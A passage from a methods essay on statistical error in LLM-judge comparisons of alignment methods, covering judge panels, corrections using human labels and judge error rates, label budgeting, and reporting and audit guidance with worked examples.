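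Round-robin assignment does not remove judge-by-prompt interaction or a bias shared by the whole panel, since a shared bias remains in the panel average. If one judge is harsh on poems, a poem's score depends on whether that judge is assigned to it, and this error shrinks only as the number of calls grows. Matching judges across methods cancels a judge's general harshness on poems, but not extra harshness toward one method's poem. The guarantee covers only the five judges in the panel, not LLM judges in general.

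An equal rotation may also be inefficient when judges differ in price. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) covers the case where the researcher knows each judge's price but not its noise level. Its method estimates the noise levels during collection and adjusts the allocation to match. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a single judge and gives more calls to items with noisier scores. Both approaches can make a score more precise, but low noise does not rule out bias, since a cheap judge that consistently favours method B also has very little noise. Extra calls on the same items also add little precision where grading noise is a small part of the error, as in Anand's MT-Bench data.

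### Correcting judges with human labels

Human labels can remove a bias that every LLM judge shares. The simplest correction rests on an identity that holds for any judge, however biased:

average human score = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score)

The researcher estimates the judge's average on many prompts, where calls are cheap, and the average difference on a smaller sample that people also score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With N judged prompts and n separate labelled ones, the variance of the corrected score is

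σ²(judge) / N + σ²(human − judge) / n

Suppose a judge gives methods A and B win rates of 60% and 52% against the same baseline on 1,000 prompts. People then label each method's answers to 200 other prompts. On those 200 prompts, the judge's win rate exceeds the human win rate by 9 points for A and by 2 points for B. Subtracting these gaps gives corrected win rates of 51% for A and 50% for B, so A's lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.

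Each method needs its own correction, because subtracting the average excess of 5.5 points from both would leave A's 8-point lead unchanged.

If the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and all the samples are independent, the judge's verdicts contribute 0.0005 to the variance of the gap and the labels contribute 0.0025. The 95% interval is about ±11 points, so the data are compatible with a large lead for either method. The judge's raw lead had a margin of only ±4 points, but that interval was centered on the wrong value.

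A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic and corresponds to the judge and the human agreeing on about three quarters of the verdicts. At that level, ignoring the judge and comparing the 200 human labels per method would give ±10 points. This is slightly better than the corrected estimate, because the full correction adds the judge's noise as well as its information.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

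corrected score = human average on labelled prompts + λ × (judge average on the other prompts − judge average on labelled prompts)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human average. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Here it is about 0.4, which narrows the margin of error to ±9 points. Labelling both methods' answers to the same prompts may narrow it further, because a judge that misinterprets a prompt may make the same mistake about both answers.

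### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older correction, from medical testing, uses the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. Sensitivity is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. If p is the share of answers the judge accepts, the estimated true share is

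(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time. The formula corrects 0.6 to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the mean-difference correction has a smaller variance in large samples than dividing by J. For win-or-loss verdicts, no such correction can be more precise than the version with the best λ without further assumptions. In the example above, correcting each method with its own error rates would give a margin of about ±19 points.

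The appeal of error rates is that one set of labels could serve every method, provided that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. This is measurement invariance across methods under another name. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, by having Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

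| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates shared by both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Separate mean differences, weighted | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction gave a worse estimate than no correction. It put Gemma 33 points behind when Gemma was ahead, and its interval excluded the true difference. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's). Only the separate mean differences put the right model ahead, and they overstated its lead.

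Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before sharing a correction. The biology results would have failed this check. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied. Alignment methods that share a base model will often be nearly tied, so passing the check is not enough to justify sharing a correction.

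A researcher with too few labels to estimate a judge's error rates precisely may still be able to set plausible upper limits on them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate and allows the error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge calls, the corrected estimate is at most as precise as one based on

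1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. They proved that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are binary and the labelled prompts are a random sample.

Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The judge can therefore save at most half the human labels. This limit holds even when the judge and people often agree, because frequent agreement doesn't make the judge informative. If people prefer a method's answer 90% of the time and the judge picks it at random 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time, but their verdicts are uncorrelated.

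In practice, the savings were often smaller. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, they came close to half in some cases but never reached it. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, binary verdicts saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself. It also often fails to apply to win rates. A method that wins half its comparisons has a "success rate" of only 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula still does apply, however. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, and the largest possible saving is ρ²:

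| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation | Labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% |

At the 70% agreement that GPT-4 reached for closely matched models, a judge would save perhaps one label in six.

Newer judges don't necessarily agree with people more often. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of the human preferences in a dataset used to estimate GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won about 76% of its comparisons, so always choosing it would have matched about 76% of the human votes in those comparisons.

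A judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can save somewhat more. Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and found that it helped consistently, but the saving stayed below half when the evaluated models were about as good as the judge or better.

### How many labels to buy, and where

The best split between judge calls and labels follows a square-root rule:

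n / N = √[σ²(human − judge) / σ²(judge) × price of a judge call / price of a label]

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives $5 as the price of a human judgment. If a judge call costs one cent, the best split under the example's variances is about 45 labels for every 1,000 judged prompts, with 96% of the money going to labels. Someone with 200 labels per method should judge about 4,400 prompts instead of 1,000. This narrows the margin on the gap only from ±10.7 to ±10.0 points, because almost all the remaining error comes from the labels.

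*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives an equivalent rule, easy to check after a study, that the labels' share of the variance should equal their share of the budget. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels and GPT-4.1 nano, about 16 times cheaper, supplied the judge scores. When 5% of 1,000 prompts were labeled, the labels took about 44% of the budget but caused about 90% of the variance. Labeling about 17% of the prompts would have been best. Labeling only 5% still gave the correct ranking of the systems 94% of the time and cost 14 times less than using GPT-5 for everything, which is a reasonable trade-off if the systems differ clearly. The paper also gives a version of the rule for spreading the cost of one set of labels over several systems, but Fiedler's results are a reason to be careful with it.

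Human labels are most useful where the LLM judge is least reliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which an LLM rates every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the types of output where LLM ratings are poor predictors of human ratings. Researchers can also use the design to work out how many LLM and human ratings they need for a given chance of detecting a difference.

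Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are creative writing, and the human-minus-judge differences have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. Assigning 50 labels to maths and 150 to creative writing, in proportion to those standard deviations, makes the labels' contribution to the variance 20% smaller than an even split would. The researcher must calculate the correction for each type separately and average the two, because pooling the labels would give creative writing too much weight.

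The usual formulas assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Their intervals may be wrong if researchers choose each new comparison based on the votes so far, for instance by concentrating on methods that are nearly tied. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides a correction for rankings built this way.

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) shows that the correction removes the judge's bias relative to the label but keeps any bias in the label itself. In its simulations, when estimates used error-prone labels without adjusting for their errors, the 95% intervals never contained the true value, even with majority-vote labels. If hurried raters prefer method B's confident tone to A's accuracy, a corrected score will reproduce that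 preference. For claims about accuracy, a few hundred labels from experts who check the answers may therefore be a better use of the budget than several thousand quick votes.

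## Reporting a comparison and auditing a published one

Most papers that compare models with an LLM judge leave out details that readers need to check the result. Anand measured how often by choosing five search queries before reading any papers. The queries returned 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. A language model successfully coded 312 from a random sample of 320, and 227 of those used a judge to compare systems. The shares that disclosed each detail were:

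| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact judge version | 38.8% |
| Whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| Control of answer order | 15.9% |

For each answer, the coding model had to quote a passage or say that the paper did not state the information. A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers and agreed with 88.0% of them. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73. Their answers about repetition differed in only one paper. They differed much more on the judge version, which the person found in 73% of the papers and the model in 53%, because the person accepted looser descriptions. Anand gives a range of 46–67% for papers that report uncertainty.

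The figure for repetition is probably too high, since it includes papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of the answers. The figure for answer order understates good practice, because some of the 227 papers graded answers one at a time and had no order to control.

Only 146 of the papers (64.3%) named both the judge and the number of prompts. Without both, readers cannot even roughly estimate the smallest gap the evaluation could detect.

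### Gains below the benchmark's floor

Anand also extracted 157 headline gains from the papers. Seventeen were MT-Bench gains, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a 0–5 scale. All seventeen were smaller than 0.54, the benchmark's MDD with one judge and 80 prompts. Nine were reported with their own prompt counts, and they were still below the MDD when it was recalculated with those counts.

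Anand is more cautious about the other benchmarks. Of the 60 gains that could be converted to the 0–5 scale, 60–73% were below a measured floor, depending on which benchmark's floor was used. Anand treats this range as an upper limit because most of the papers used tests and grading prompts whose floors nobody has measured. Of 53 win-rate gains, 37 were below the floor for one judge and 27 below the floor for two.

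These results don't show that the gains are false. But the fact that all seventeen are positive is only weak evidence that they are real, since researchers usually report the methods that came out ahead.

Papers that disclose more about their evaluation may also report larger gains. When Anand applied the MT-Bench floor to all 60 gains, 40% of those from papers that named the judge and the number of prompts exceeded it, compared with 24% of the rest. But these groups contain only 35 and 25 gains, so the 16-point difference could easily be due to chance.

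### What to report

A paper that claims one alignment method beats another should include the following:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and the evaluator population | They determine whether disagreement between evaluators counts as error |
| The number of checkpoints and training runs per method, with each run's score | One run per method can't separate a better method from a lucky seed |
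| The judge's exact version, full prompt, scale, answer order and rule for ties | Changing any of these can change the scores of identical outputs |
| Who the human raters were, what they saw and how many rated each output | Experts, crowd workers and users may prefer different methods |
| Any ancestry that the evaluators share with the training data | A related evaluator may favour the method that learned its preferences |
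| Variance components with intervals | Other researchers can use them to plan a study with a different design |
| The MDD beside every gap | Readers can see whether the design could detect a gap of that size |
| The gap according to each evaluator | An average can conceal a reversal |
| The outputs and individual scores | Others can recalculate the error or try a new judge on the same outputs |

Papers should also use different words for repeated training and repeated grading. Anand discarded two earlier automatic coders partly because they couldn't tell training runs from evaluation runs, and human readers can make the same mistake.

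The rule for ties can determine whether a small gain appears in a comparison. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built answers from checklists, so they knew which answer in each pair was more complete. With the usual instruction, Qwen 2.5 32B declared a winner in 26% of its judgments of equally complete answers. When one answer had an extra required element, the judge picked that answer 94% of the time. A stricter instruction to declare ties eliminated the false preferences, but the judge then picked the answer with the extra element only half the time and called the other pairs ties. It still picked the more complete answer whenever the difference was five elements.

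Ties can also make agreement figures misleading. Norman and colleagues report that the best judges matched about 85% of human votes on MT-Bench but had a κ of only about 0.5. They attribute the drop to the correction for chance. If chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, the correction gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The rest of the drop probably comes from the 85% excluding comparisons that people called ties, while κ appears to include them. A paper should therefore state which comparisons each figure covers.

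The program that reads the judge's replies is also part of the measurement. In a later version of their study, Usami and colleagues ran 612 judgments with Devstral Small 2, and their program rejected 211 replies because the judge had wrapped its verdict in formatting marks. It rejected 188 of 306 replies with one judging prompt and 23 of 306 with another. A win rate calculated from the remaining replies would not show this loss. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends reporting the score range, the rule for extracting scores, and whether the score is the judge's written answer or an average weighted by the probabilities of the possible answers.

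Researchers should save the raw replies as well as the scores. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and one pair's accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first and last rounds. Their program kept only the verdicts and counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the debate and how much from replacing faulty votes.

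Saving the outputs also lets another judge score them if the original judge becomes unavailable. One of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable partway through, when its provider restricted access. Knowing a judge's exact version is little use if nobody can run it.

If a paper gives a reliability coefficient, it should also say how much the things measured vary in quality. Otherwise, readers could mistake a property of the outputs for a property of the judge. On Zhu's set of answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts.

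The main result can still be short. An invented example might read:

> Three training runs per method, all starting from Llama 3.1 8B, answered the same 500 prompts. Averaged over six current LLM judges from four vendors, B's win rate was 4.1 points above A's (95% interval 1.0 to 7.2, MDD 3.1). The lead ranged from 1.2 to 7.5 points across judges. The largest came from the judge that labelled B's training pairs, and without that judge the average lead was 3.4 points. No human raters took part.

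The judging prompt, variance components and individual scores can go in an appendix.

### How other proposals differ

Several researchers have proposed standard documentation for LLM judges. Most of these proposals cover the judge, but a claim about alignment methods also needs evidence about the comparison.

The Judge Datasheet from Usami and colleagues comes closest to a specification for a measuring instrument. It reports the judge's "dark current", or how often the judge prefers one of two identical or empty answers. This rate was 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for two larger Qwen models. The datasheet also records the smallest difference in quality that the judge can reliably detect.

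The most useful entry for comparing methods shows whether an evaluator prefers one of two equally good answers because of its position or because of the answer itself. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B both picked a winner almost every time. Llama chose the same position in both orders for 97% of the pairs, so swapping the order would cancel nearly all of its false preferences. Qwen did this for 53% of the pairs, but for another 45% it preferred the same answer in both orders. Swapping can't remove this second kind of preference, which could favour one method's style.

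Even so, the answers used to test a judge don't come from either of the methods it later compares. A judge can therefore have an excellent datasheet and still favour one method's outputs for a reason the test didn't cover.

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before using a judge:

- report agreement corrected for chance
- swap the order of the answers
- repeat judgments at least three times without stored replies
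- use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness
- check for position bias even if the judge is highly consistent.

The two-benchmark rule has good support. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked near the bottom on JudgeBench, where labels depend on correctness. A judge's agreement with people on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the judge will suit another.

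*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of the context. Researchers answer 45 questions on topics including the judge's version and prompt, the intended audience, the values behind the criteria and the harm a wrong result could cause. They also report which prompts and models they tried first, which is valuable because someone could try ten judging prompts and report only the one that favours their method. However, none of the questions covers variance components or an MDD, so a researcher could answer all 45 without finding out whether the gap exceeds the measurement error.

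The first item on a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is whether the LLM evaluated other models' outputs or annotated other text. This distinction is helpful because a judge's accuracy in labelling text is weak evidence of whether it treats two alignment methods equally.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) comes closest to a standard for comparisons. It recommends that researchers state what they are deciding about, such as a single response or a whole system, before they choose the judge. It also recommends calculating uncertainty at that level and confirming a result on new data after any tuning of the judge. Some of its other items, such as the judge's average bias and how often scores cross a threshold, matter more for deciding whether a method meets a standard than for ranking two methods.

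The proposals differ on length bias. Norman and colleagues found so little of it that they recommend giving it less prominence, while Yang and colleagues include a padding test in their minimum requirements. The padding test seems worth keeping, since Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges often penalize good answers that have been padded.

Norman and colleagues also seem to disagree with Anand about repeated grading. They require at least three runs, while Anand favours one, based on budget calculations. The two recommendations are compatible if researchers repeat the grading on a small sample to measure the judge's consistency, then spend the rest of the budget on more prompts and judges.

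A fixed reliability threshold, such as the 0.7 that Choi and colleagues use, is harder to defend. If Zhu is right, the same judge could pass when outputs are varied and fail when they are similar, as outputs from sibling checkpoints tend to be.

According to Anand, the standard advice on evaluation statistics, which Miller set out in 2024, covers the error from sampling prompts and from variation in a model's answers. That advice works well for tests with known answers, but it leaves out disagreement between LLM judges.

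### Auditing a claim of 7.4 against 7.2

Suppose a paper reports that method B scored 7.4 on MT-Bench and method A scored 7.2, with one judge and one checkpoint per method. Because of rounding, the gap could be from 0.1 to 0.3. A gap of 0.2 is 0.11 on the 0–5 scale that Anand used. The floor for one judge and 80 prompts is 0.54 on that scale, about five times as large. To reach it, B would need to lead by almost a full point on MT-Bench.

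That floor applies to a claim about LLM judges in general. For a claim about one fixed judge, the system-by-judge variance drops out, and the floor is

1.96 × √[2 × (0.286 + 0.267 + 0.12) / 80] = 0.25

This is still more than twice the gap. On Anand's figures, the paper hasn't even shown that its own judge would prefer B on a new set of similar questions.

If the paper's scores are public, a reader can test the narrower claim directly by averaging the two grades for each question, subtracting A's average from B's, and finding the standard deviation of the 80 differences. A lead of 0.2 is distinguishable from zero only if that standard deviation is below about 0.9 points. If it were 2 points, the 95% interval would run from −0.24 to 0.64, and detecting a lead of 0.2 would take about 385 questions. This test does not account for random variation between training runs.

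The paper also has a reasonable defense. Anand's floor comes from a general rubric, while the paper presumably used MT-Bench's own grading prompt. Anand's results with that prompt imply a floor of about 0.47 for 80 questions. If the six current judges' higher ceiling comes entirely from less disagreement, using only those judges with the general rubric would give a floor of about 0.39.

The choice of systems could matter much more, since A and B are probably sibling checkpoints and Anand's systems were not. For a claim about judges in general, the gap of 0.11 would reach the floor only if the error variance fell to about 4% of Anand's figure. For a claim about one judge, it would have to fall to about 19%. A drop to 19% seems possible for very similar checkpoints, but a drop to 4% would require extraordinary agreement.

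The paper might also report similar gains with several base models, which would make a lucky training run a less likely explanation. But if the same judge scored every model, its preference for B's style would affect every result. Adding four judges would take only 1,280 more calls. With Anand's variance components, that would lower the floor to about 0.28, so even five judges probably couldn't settle the question with these 80 prompts.

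The claim is therefore unresolved. If the floor of 0.54 did apply and nothing else were known about the methods, there would be about a 66% chance that B was really better. That would justify investigating B further, but not announcing an improvement.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports. A gap is "clear" if its 95% interval excludes zero and accounts for every source of error relevant to the claim. These wordings all concern preferences, so a claim that B is more accurate also needs tests with known answers or experts who check the responses.

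| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| One judge and one checkpoint per method, with no clear gap | "B scored higher in this test, but the difference is unresolved" |
| The same design with a clear gap | "This checkpoint of B is preferred by this judge" |
| One judge and several training runs per method, with a clear gap | "This judge prefers models trained with B in this setting" |
| Several judges from a stated population scoring several runs, with a clear average gap | "LLM judges of this kind prefer B on average" |
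| Several human raters of a stated kind scoring several runs, with a clear average gap | "People of this kind prefer B on average" |
| Clear gaps in opposite directions | "The better method depends on the evaluator" |
| Clear gaps in B's favour from people, LLM judges and reward models, including evaluators unrelated to the training data | "B is better across evaluators for the models, data and prompts tested" |
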